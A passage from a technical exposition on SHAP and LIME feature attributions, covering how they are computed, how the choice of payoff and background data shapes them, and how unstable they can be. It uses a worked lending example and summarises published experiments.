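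For some models, SHAP values can be computed without going through every subset of features. In a linear model with the interventional payoff, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. For trees, the standard tool is TreeSHAP, an algorithm that Lundberg and others published in 2020. A tree's score is a sum over its leaves, and whether an applicant reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the way there, so the algorithm can work through the leaves instead of the subsets. The same approach covers forests and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' Shapley values.

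In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) found that, for any model whose features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, apart from a moderate amount of extra arithmetic. The average is easy to compute for linear regression, trees and sums of trees. For neural networks with sigmoid units, and even for logistic regression, it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method for problems of this kind.

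The difficulty of computing SHAP values also depends on the payoff. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard with the conditional payoff and the training data as the population, even for a model that just outputs one of its features. They concluded that no fix would let the original TreeSHAP algorithm compute exact conditional values quickly. Marzouk and colleagues later confirmed that for trees and linear models, baseline and interventional values are fast to compute while conditional ones are hard. They found that even baseline values are hard to compute for neural networks.

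They also show that exact interventional values are feasible to compute when a forest averages its trees' scores, but not when it outputs the class that most trees vote for, even with the same trees.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends fast, exact computation of SHAP values to tensor trains, which are models that multiply a chain of small arrays and can represent any decision tree. Exact values are harder to compute for neural networks, and the goal of *Verified SHAP* (2026) is to find provable bounds on those values.

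### Estimating the rest

For other models, software has to estimate the attributions by sampling. The simplest method draws joining orders at random and averages what each feature adds. The estimate is correct on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP samples subsets and runs its regression on those, so every score helps to estimate all the attributions. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer calls to the classifier than order sampling to reach the same accuracy.

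Programmers have since improved KernelSHAP by sampling each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this usually helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences between each subset's payoff and its complement's. If the features are A, B and C, for example, adding 0.1 to the payoffs of both {A} and {B, C} changes no attribution. Pairing lets the regression separate out this shared part of the payoffs and ignore it.

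LeverageSHAP, introduced by Musco and Witter in 2025, changes how the program draws subsets. As *RelShap* (2026) describes it, the program first picks a size, with all sizes about equally likely, and then a random subset of that size, so very small and very large subsets no longer dominate. The number of calls these methods need grows far more slowly than 2ᴹ. *Adalina* (2026) proves that for unbiased versions of KernelSHAP, with or without the new sampling, a number of calls proportional to M log M is enough for a fixed total error. For the regression versions, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that on the order of M log² M calls are enough for LeverageSHAP and M log⁴ M for KernelSHAP.

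The newest estimators use a second surrogate. RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the sampled payoffs, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses boosted trees only to find the interactions that matter, then runs a regression that includes them. Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods on 30 predictions per task, with roughly 100 calls per feature. These are some of the mean squared errors:

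| Task (number of features) | Random orders | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, neural network (14) | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer records, boosted trees (30) | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| Health survey, boosted trees (79) | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime statistics, boosted trees (101) | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

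The errors are comparable only within a row, because the models' outputs have different scales. OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight tasks, but it needs enough calls to detect the interactions. Its own running time also grows with the cube of the number of calls. All these figures measure the distance from the exact Shapley values for a given payoff, and a better estimator cannot correct an unsuitable payoff.

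### Plots, probabilities and log-odds

The SHAP software can draw a waterfall plot for a single decision. The plot starts at the base value and adds one bar per feature, pointing right for positive attributions and left for negative ones, until it reaches the score. For the lender's applicant, with the population reference, the plot would start at 0.475, add bars of 0.2625 and 0.1625, and end at 0.9.

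A summary plot covers many decisions. It has one row per feature, and each row has one dot per person, placed by the SHAP value and coloured by the feature's own value. The software usually ranks the rows by the average size of the SHAP values, ignoring their signs. Over the lender's whole population, these averages are 0.225 for steady income, 0.125 for low debt and 0 for credit history.

The numbers also depend on the scale of the output. For boosted trees, the software often explains log-odds by default, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. With the all-zero reference, the explanation of the same applicant in log-odds is

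2.20 = −1.39 + 2.22 + 1.37 + 0

and 2.20 is the log-odds of 0.9. There is no fixed way to convert the 2.22 for steady income into percentage points. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98. The base value shifts as well: the population's average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.498, not 0.475.

In logistic regression, a lot can depend on this choice. The model's log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so the shortcut for linear models applies and anyone can work out the SHAP values by hand. Its probabilities are a curved function of that sum, and Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that this makes computing the exact SHAP values #P-hard. The curve also makes the features interact, because the amount one feature adds to the probability depends on how high the others have already raised it.

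### Additive models, and what interactions hide

SHAP is at its most informative when there are no interactions. In an additive model, such as f₁(income) + f₂(debt), each feature has its own function. When income joins, its function changes from its average over the population to its value for this applicant, and this change is the same in every order. The SHAP value is therefore

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ

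In an additive model, plotting a feature's SHAP values reproduces the model's own curve for that feature, shifted to an average of zero. Bordt and von Luxburg proved this for the interventional payoff, however correlated the features are. With the conditional payoff, the result requires independent features. Bordt and von Luxburg also checked it on an additive model trained on American census data. They plotted one feature's KernelSHAP values for many people, and the points fell almost exactly on the model's curve.

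In other models, a feature's SHAP value is its own effect plus half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. With the population reference, our applicant's steady income has an effect of 0.225 and an interaction of 0.075, so its SHAP value is 0.225 + 0.075/2 = 0.2625. For an applicant with steady income but high debt, the interaction is −0.075, and the SHAP value of steady income is 0.1875. A plot of SHAP values against income would therefore show two different values for people with the same income. Bordt and von Luxburg say this is why such plots usually show scattered points instead of a clean curve.

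Readers cannot recover the interactions from the attributions alone. Suppose a second lender uses the score 0.2 + 0.45A + 0.25B, which has no interaction. With an all-zero reference, our applicant gets the same score from both lenders and the same explanation of 0.2, 0.45, 0.25 and 0. But if she lost her steady income, the second lender's score would fall by 0.45 and the first lender's by 0.6. Interactions can also cancel out, so that a feature gets zero even though the model uses it in several places.

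Interaction indices report the joint effects separately. For a pair of features i and j, the basic quantity is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which is what the two add together beyond what they add individually. The Shapley interaction index, which Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) describe in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, averages this over the subsets S of the other features, again with equal total weight for each subset size. A positive index means that the features reinforce each other, and a negative one that they are partly redundant. For steady income and low debt, with an all-zero reference, it is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3. Taking half of that away from each single attribution leaves 0.3 for income and 0.1 for debt, and the explanation now matches the lender's formula term by term.

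Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values extend this to groups of up to n features. Two other families, the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices, generally divide the prediction differently. All three agree when n is at least as large as the biggest interaction in the model, provided the payoff is interventional or the features are independent. But even 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and large interactions are hard to measure. On an artificial checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but even with up to a million samples for each payoff, they could estimate a seven-way interaction only well enough to detect it.

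### Texts with hundreds of words

Interactions matter particularly in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. Yet hiding "never" makes the model classify the review as negative, because the praise comes from the two words together.

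Older interaction indices can handle only about 20 features, barely enough for the words in one sentence. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions have much effect on the output. It chooses which words to hide using patterns from error-correcting codes, the techniques that let a receiver reconstruct a garbled message. From the model's responses, it can work out which groups of words matter without trying every group. Even so, a text of 100 words takes about 20,000 calls to the model if the groups can have up to five words.

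Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by about a factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output for texts with random words hidden, and extracts the most important interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. Fixed formulas convert these terms into Shapley values or any of the usual interaction indices, with no further calls to the language model.

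ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15 to 25% better than a linear surrogate on reviews and reading passages of 256 to 512 words, and on two other tasks with dozens of features. Butler and colleagues add that ordinary SHAP values do worse on this test than guessing the average output every time. The test puts SHAP at somewhat of a disadvantage because it hides words at random, while SHAP's kernel gives more weight to copies with nearly everything present or nearly everything hidden. But it shows that a list of single-word attributions can be a poor guide to what the model does with the rest of the text when some words are hidden.

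For longer inputs, users can divide the text into larger parts. Kang and colleagues treated whole sentences as features when they explained answers drawn from several Wikipedia articles. Both methods replace an omitted part, whatever its size, with a mask marker, so the attributions also depend on how the language model processes masked text.

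## What it means to leave a feature out

When LIME or SHAP treats a feature as absent, it has to substitute another value. In the earlier example, one applicant got two different explanations, one from filling the gaps with zeros and the other from using values from the population. The choice matters more when features are correlated, because it can determine whether a feature the classifier never uses gets credit for the decision.

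### Three ways to fill the gap

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define the baseline, interventional and conditional payoffs exactly. Let x be the applicant and S the set of features that the software keeps. The payoff v(S) can be:

- Baseline: f(x on S, r elsewhere), where r is one fixed reference input.
- Marginal, also called interventional: the average of f(x on S, b elsewhere) over all rows b of the background data, which are a set of reference examples.
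- Conditional: the average of f over people who have the same values as x on S.

To compute the marginal payoff, the software takes each background row and overwrites the features in S with the applicant's values. The row's other values still fit together because they come from one person, but they may not fit the applicant's. Some methods draw every missing value from a different row, which also breaks the links among the missing values. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a score x₁ × x₂, where the two features are both 1 in half the rows and both 0 in the rest. The average score is 0.5 over whole rows but 0.25 over separately drawn values, so the two explanations start from different numbers.

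Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff, but Jullum, Olsen and colleagues report in *shapr* (2025) that almost all Shapley software computes only marginal values. Lundberg and Lee also offered a cruder shortcut, which replaces each missing feature with its average. This gives the same result as the marginal payoff if the model is linear.

### A credit history that copies income

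Suppose that every applicant with a steady income has a long credit history and nobody else does, so that C always equals A. Low debt is independent of both, and half the applicants have each advantage. The formula still doesn't use C. For the applicant with all three advantages, the payoffs are:

| Features kept | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
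| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.475 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The columns differ only where the software keeps C and drops A. The marginal version then fills in A from the whole population, where half the people have a steady income. The conditional version averages only over people with a long credit history, all of whom have a steady income. Averaging over the orders of joining gives these explanations, with the shares of A, B and C in that order:

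Marginal: 0.9 = 0.475 + 0.2625 + 0.1625 + 0

Conditional: 0.9 = 0.475 + 0.125 + 0.175 + 0.125

In the conditional version, credit history adds 0.225 in the two orders where it joins first and 0.3 in the one order where it joins after debt but before income. It adds nothing in the other three, so its average contribution is 0.125.

The marginal numbers measure how the score depends on the values someone enters into the lender's system, while the conditional numbers measure how much each fact about the applicant changes the score we would expect her to get. Her credit history changes that expected score because it shows that she has a steady income. Both sets of numbers are correct, but researchers disagree about which an explanation should give.

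### Should an unused feature get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the missing inputs should keep their usual distribution, whatever the values of the known inputs. They separate the facts about a person from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. Steady incomes and long credit histories go together in the world, but anyone can type in one without the other, and typing in a value for one input doesn't change the rest. This gives the marginal payoff, which is called "interventional" because in the theory of causation an intervention sets a variable by hand instead of observing it. The argument relies on only one causal fact, that the inputs cause the output. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software was right and their definition was wrong. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving"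 the software to match the definition.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional explanations could mislead auditors. Even if a classifier ignores a feature, as a rule requires, a conditional explanation may give that feature a large attribution and make the auditor think the classifier broke the rule. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression in which seven of the ten features had zero weight, and all seven got nonzero conditional attributions. They prefer the baseline payoff.

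In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues regard the same behaviour as an advantage. They trained a neural network on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to stop depending on the sex column. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and had similar conditional attributions, but the marginal attribution for sex dropped to zero. The lender could do something similar by replacing A with C in its formula. No applicant's score would change, but the marginal credit of 0.2625 would move from income to credit history. The conditional attributions would stay the same, because they depend only on the scores of applicants who exist.

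A marginal attribution of zero for sex is correct if the auditor is enforcing a rule against using sex as an input, but misleading if the concern is that decisions depend on sex through other columns. A nonzero conditional attribution doesn't prove discrimination either, because sex can get credit whenever it is correlated with a feature that the classifier has good reason to use.

### Applicants who could not exist

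Combining one person's sex with another person's medical record can produce a pregnant man. Marginal and baseline payoffs include the classifier's scores for such records, although it saw nothing like them in training. The lender's marginal explanation, for example, uses the scores of applicants with a steady income and a short credit history, and there are no such applicants. That is harmless as long as the formula ignores C. But suppose the lender adds the term 0.1 × (A − C). It is zero for every real applicant, so no score changes. The marginal explanation, however, becomes

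0.9 = 0.475 + 0.3125 + 0.1625 − 0.05

and the applicant's long credit history now seems to have counted against her. A trained model can contain terms like this by accident, since the training data do nothing to rule them out.

Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in, garbage-out problem and tested it on artificial data where they knew the right answer. Each of 20 features was a noisy reading of one hidden switch, but in 1% of the records the first five features showed the opposite setting. A detector identified these outliers perfectly. The first five features should have had the largest attributions for each outlier, because they disagreed with the rest. Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was the most. The marginal method had created new outliers by splicing together records with different switch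 settings. Conditional explanations failed much less often.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, compared the two approaches on a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' accounts, which they sorted into 12 groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method lowered it most under ordinary KernelSHAP. They also ran simulations in which they defined the conditional values as correct. In one with a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than every conditional method once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. The simulations therefore show that marginal values are poor estimates of conditional values when features are correlated, but not which of the two makes the better explanation.

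Conditional payoffs avoid impossible records, but they are hard to estimate because each subset of features needs its own conditional distribution. Looking for people in the data with exactly the same values soon fails. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if nobody else shares any of the applicant's values, every feature gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. Aas and colleagues either assumed a standard shape for the joint distribution or gave more weight to people who resembled the applicant. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained to make predictions from new tables. These methods all model the data, and their errors carry over into the explanation of the classifier.

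### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They add that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists, even for the same lender and applicant. If the analyst leaves out credit history because the formula doesn't use it, steady income gets 0.2625 and low debt gets 0.1625. If the analyst includes it, steady income and its copy, credit history, get 0.25 between them, and low debt gets 0.175.

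Kumar and colleagues also doubt that either version matches what people mean by importance. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP compares the applicant's score with the average, which may be a score nobody gets. Here the average is 0.475, and no applicant has that score. People also choose a few relevant comparisons, whereas a Shapley value averages over all subsets of the features.

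*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that marginal and conditional values suit different purposes. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they changed features to their average values one at a time, starting with those that had the highest attributions. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because conditional values assigned credit to features that the model hardly used. The test favours marginal values because, for a linear model, they measure exactly this kind of change, but it is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which features affect the lender's prediction.

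In their other experiment, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes the model had left out. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI and true to the data for discovery tasks like this one. An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports the second recommendation. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional attributions for a single forest trained on all ten features.

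*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues for conditional values on the grounds that the alternatives emphasize a model's algebra too much and the statistics of the data too little. Amoukou and Brunel describe a fault that both marginal and conditional values have. In their model with a switch feature, SHAP can give credit to features that are switched off for the input in question, because it averages over both settings of the switch. This happens even when all the features are independent, which makes marginal and conditional values the same.

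### Bringing in causes

Conditional payoffs use correlations and ignore what causes what. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) instead bases payoffs on what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world, which would change the feature's effects but not its causes. For the lender, the answer depends on why A and C coincide. If a steady income leads to a long credit history, giving people a longer history would not give them an income. The causal attributions then equal the marginal ones, and credit history gets zero. The same is true if some third factor produces both. But if a long credit history leads to a steady income, perhaps because employers check credit records, the causal attributions equal the conditional ones, and credit history gets 0.125, all for its indirect effect through income.

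Heskes and colleagues describe a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. Marginal attributions are identical for two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter. A causal explanation can also credit the season and reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

An earlier variant, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. If credit history leads to income, credit history gets 0.25 and income gets zero. The shapr package can compute both variants, but the user has to supply the causal information, which isn't in the classifier and may be disputed.

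### LIME has the same problem

For tables, LIME normally changes each column independently. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that if a table stores occupation as a set of yes/no columns, LIME can create people with two occupations or none. Treating occupation as a single column prevents this, but LIME still picks the occupation without regard to the person's age or education.

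Giving nearby copies more weight doesn't help, because a copy can be close to the original and still be impossible. If C always equals A, no applicant can have a steady income without a long credit history, or the reverse. But LIME gives a copy that lacks only one of these more weight than the realistic copy that lacks both, because it differs from the original in only one feature.

Covering patches of an image with a flat colour produces a picture unlike ordinary photographs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to answer "dog" for any picture with many random black pixels. If the software blacks out pixels to explain a photograph of a dog, the explanation will partly reflect how the classifier reacts to black pixels. This is less of a problem for a text classifier that only counts words,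 since any real text lacks most words.

### Compared with whom?

A marginal attribution is the average of the baseline attributions for all the background rows, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves. The choice of background data therefore determines whom the explanation compares the applicant with. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0.6 and refuses an applicant who has low debt but no steady income, with a score of 0.3. Her marginal attributions are:

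| Background data | Average score | Lack of steady income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.475 | −0.2625 | +0.0875 |
| Approved applicants only | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Refused applicants only | 0.333 | −0.15 | +0.117 |

Her low debt counts in her favour when she is compared with all applicants, but it gets zero when she is compared with approved applicants, because they all have low debt too. If she asks why she was refused when others were approved, the second row has the answer. Heskes and colleagues describe the background as a choice of what counts as normal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers report such choices with every result.

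Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the reference to suit the person who will use the explanation. For a refused applicant, the reference could be someone of the same age, so that age gets a score of zero and the explanation covers only things she could change. That may be more useful to her, but a reader who doesn't know about the reference could conclude that the lender ignores age.

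## When the explanation changes but the classifier does not

An applicant can get two different explanations even if the lender changes nothing about its classifier. Comparing her with different background data is one way to produce them. Running the same software twice is another, because LIME and KernelSHAP both draw random samples. Three kinds of instability are worth separating, because they have different causes and different remedies:

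| What changes | What stays the same | How to measure the instability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draws | The input and all settings | How much the attributions, or the features listed, differ between repeated runs |
| The input, very slightly | All settings | The change in the attributions divided by the change in the input |
| A setting, such as the kernel width or the binning of a feature | The person whose decision it is | The change in the attributions divided by the change between repeated runs |

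### The same input, explained twice

Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel gives distant copies less weight. This limits the influence of a strange copy far from the input, but it also reduces the number of copies that matter. With a narrow kernel, the fit may depend on a handful of nearby copies, which differ from run to run.

Sampling noise is easiest to calculate for the simplest SHAP estimator, which averages over random joining orders. With the all-zero reference, the lender's applicant gets 0.3 for steady income in half the orders and 0.6 in the other half, so a single order never gives the correct value of 0.45. The typical error is 0.015 with 100 orders and 0.0075 with 400.

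*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures that anyone can compute by repeating the explanation. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of listed features that two runs have in common. Suppose the first and third runs list income, debt and age, and the second lists income, debt and credit history. The first and third runs share all three features, and each shares two of three with the second, so the VSI is 7/9, or 78%. The order of the features and the size and sign of their weights do not affect the VSI.

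The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistent the coefficients are across repeated runs. For each run, the software computes a 95% confidence interval around each feature's coefficient. For each feature, it then finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and it averages these shares over the features. The CSI can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot, as long as they vary no more than their estimated errors allow. This is because two correct 95% intervals of equal width overlap more than 99% of the time, whether they are narrow or wide.

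Visani and colleagues tried the indices on boosted trees that predicted defaults from 20 features of Italian loan records. They used LIME to explain the prediction for the same reliable borrower ten times under each of two groups of settings. Under the first, the explanations agreed, and the borrower's credit bureau score and lack of unpaid instalments ranked highest. Under the second, which had a poorly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, each run gave a different explanation, which someone who ran LIME only once would not have noticed.

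In later results, the repeatability of LIME and KernelSHAP varies widely and depends heavily on the number of features they have to explain. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, used 22 datasets of event logs, such as the steps in treating sepsis patients or handling traffic fines. For each explanation, they added events in order of importance until those events alone settled the prediction. They computed the VSI of these sets over ten random seeds. For a neural network, LIME's VSI ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 and tended to be lower when the sequences were longer. KernelSHAP scored between 0.78 and 1 on seven datasets with few types of event, but only 0.23 to 0.34 on three with more than 300 types. It ran out of memory on the other 12.

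In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) studied KernelSHAP's errors by explaining one prediction about a person's income 250 times. They split the error into bias, which pushes every run in the same direction, and variance, which makes runs differ. Almost all of the error was variance, which was inversely proportional to the number of samples. They could prove this rate only for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. But the original is the better choice in practice, since the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy on their four datasets. Sampling each subset together with its complement made the original about nine times faster on average.

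Because the variance shrinks at a known rate, the software can estimate it during the run and decide when to stop. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. For the lender's applicant that gap is 0.45, so the standard deviation would have to fall to 0.0045, which takes about 1,100 random joining orders. Pairing each order with its reverse needs far fewer orders here. Income comes before debt in one order and after it in the other, so a single pair gives (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45.

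### Two inputs that are almost the same

More samples cannot help if the explanation really is different for two applicants who are nearly identical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whose photograph of a dog showed how far an explanation can move while the prediction stands still, proposed measuring this with a local version of what mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

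Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, the double bars stand for length, and the maximum covers all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. A large L(x) means some tiny change in the input produces a big change in the explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME and SHAP on two classifiers that each had only two features. Both methods gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network the explanations varied considerably within small neighbourhoods. They also estimated L at 100 test points on several standard datasets. According to a review by Galinkin (2022), *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, they found methods that alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP, less consistent than methods that use a network's gradients. They used L to compare methods and set no threshold for an acceptable value, since how much change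 is reasonable depends on what the explanation is for.

The measure also picks up noise between runs, because two runs on the same input already differ, and dividing that difference by a very small distance gives a very large number. It depends on units, so measuring an applicant's income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars can multiply L by a thousand. It also treats every feature alike, so one volatile feature that nobody looks at can determine the result.

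*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) avoids some of these problems with an index called CIES. The authors add random noise of about 3% to each numerical feature, explain the altered input, and repeat this 20 times. The index is 1 minus the average change in the attributions, measured as a fraction of the original explanation's size. Changes in the top feature count twice as much as changes in the second and three times as much as changes in the third. A score of 1 means nothing changed, and 0 means the change was at least as large as the original explanation.

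How stable a classifier's explanations appear depends on the measure. Averaged over the experiments, random forests and CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, had almost the same CIES (0.927 and 0.924). On a score based on L, where 1 is also best, forests got 0.839 and CatBoost only 0.307. Văduva and colleagues attribute the gap to a few unimportant but volatile features. Different units may also contribute. SHAP software often explains boosted trees in log-odds and forests in probabilities, and only CIES divides by the size of the explanation.

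Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, use ranks instead. They average the correlation between the original ranking of the features and the rankings for neighbouring inputs, leaving out neighbours whose predicted class differs. They warn that how the neighbours are generated can strongly affect the score. Their method moves an input slightly towards real examples, to avoid creating neighbours that describe people who couldn't exist.

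### When the jump is in the classifier

An explanation that jumps is not always at fault. Suppose the lender counts an income as steady after 24 months in the same job. One applicant with low debt has been in her job for 23 months and another for 24. Compared with all applicants, their marginal SHAP explanations are:

0.3 = 0.475 − 0.2625 + 0.0875 (23 months)

0.9 = 0.475 + 0.2625 + 0.1625 (24 months)

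Income's attribution has changed sign over a single month, but the main reason for the decision has also changed. A smoother change in the explanation would hide the cut-off from someone who missed it by a month.

An explanation can correctly change even when the score does not. For example, another lender's classifier gives 0.9 to anyone with a steady income or low debt and 0.2 to anyone with neither. An applicant with low debt scores 0.9 after 23 months and still scores 0.9 after 24, when her income counts as steady. With the all-zero reference, her low debt gets the full 0.7 at 23 months. At 24 months, income and debt get 0.35 each, because either alone would be enough. Both explanations are correct, because without low debt she would score 0.2 at 23 months but 0.9 at 24.

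*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a limit on how fast exact SHAP values can change. In the simplest case, if the classifier's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the list of SHAP values changes by at most 2√d × L, where d is the number of features. With 25 features that limit is 10L, so the explanation may still change much faster than the score. But with a fixed reference or background, a sudden jump in exact SHAP values has to come from a jump in the classifier's score, either at the input or at an altered copy of it.

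By default, LIME groups the numeric values in a table into bins. This can make its explanation jump when an applicant's income crosses the edge of a bin, even if the classifier's score rises in a straight line.

Văduva and colleagues removed sampling noise by computing exact SHAP values for tree models on data about customers, loans and employees, but the explanations still changed. For models trained on the original data, the average CIES was between 0.81 and 0.97. LIME's scores for the same kinds of model were lower in every case, between 0.52 and 0.83, though they include LIME's noise between runs. One classifier that predicted which employees would leave averaged 0.70, but its scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89.

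Văduva and colleagues then checked whether explanations changed most where predictions changed most. The correlation between explanation stability and prediction stability was 0.72 for random forests and 0.33 to 0.44 for three kinds of boosted trees. They conclude that for boosted trees, most of the variation in explanation stability is separate from the stability of the predictions. The example of the second lender shows why this result does not show that SHAP is at fault. Văduva and colleagues measured how the score changed at the input itself, but SHAP also uses the classifier's scores for copies of the input with features missing, and those can jump when the input's own score does not. They add that the distinction makes little difference to a manager who receives inconsistent explanations. It does matter to anyone deciding what to fix, because a better explainer would not stop the classifier's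 scores from jumping.

### The same person under other settings

Changing the kernel width moved the lender's LIME weight for steady income from 0.45 to 0.60, and in other classifiers it reversed the sign of a feature's weight. Drawing more copies does not remove these differences, because it only makes LIME's estimates more accurate for the chosen width.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses a version of LIME that adds random noise to numerical inputs instead of deleting parts of them. Its explanations change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs, where G is the steepest slope of the classifier's score and σ is the spread of the noise. Halving σ makes the explanation more local but doubles this limit.

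Other settings that affect the explanation are chosen before the explainer runs. For example, engineers often group ages into bands for reasons unrelated to explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a classifier fixed and explained its prediction about one person's income twice. With the exact age, SHAP ranked age first, with a weight of 0.99. They then divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell to fifth, with a weight of 0.37, although the predicted class was the same.

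They explain the effect with an imaginary loan applicant aged 30. If most people in the dataset are older, SHAP may attribute a large share of the difference from the average to her age. If the data show only whether someone is under 50, she looks like most other people, so age can explain less of the difference. Hwang and colleagues also found shifts of up to 20 places, but only after retraining the classifier on the new bands. In other experiments, they kept the classifier fixed and chose bands to make age look unimportant, which usually lowered age's average rank on two census datasets. They did not test LIME.

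### Six ways to bin one column

Patel ran a controlled comparison of SHAP and LIME on a forest of 200 trees that predicted from American census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Patel froze the forest after training, then used both methods to explain its predictions for 120 people, first with their exact ages and then with ages sorted into three, five or ten bins. The bins had either equal widths or equal numbers of people, which makes six binned conditions. In these, the forest received the midpoint of each person's bin instead of their exact age. At the end, Patel checked that no tree had changed.

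KernelSHAP used 1,500 subsets and 40 background records, with three repeats. LIME used 5,000 copies, with five repeats. Patel switched off LIME's own binning because it would have binned age even in the condition meant to have exact ages.

The important control was a measurement of noise. Patel ran each explainer on the original data with different random seeds and recorded how much the attribution of age moved when nothing else changed. The median movement was 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table gives the median change caused by binning as a multiple of the same explainer's noise:

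| Bins for age | SHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

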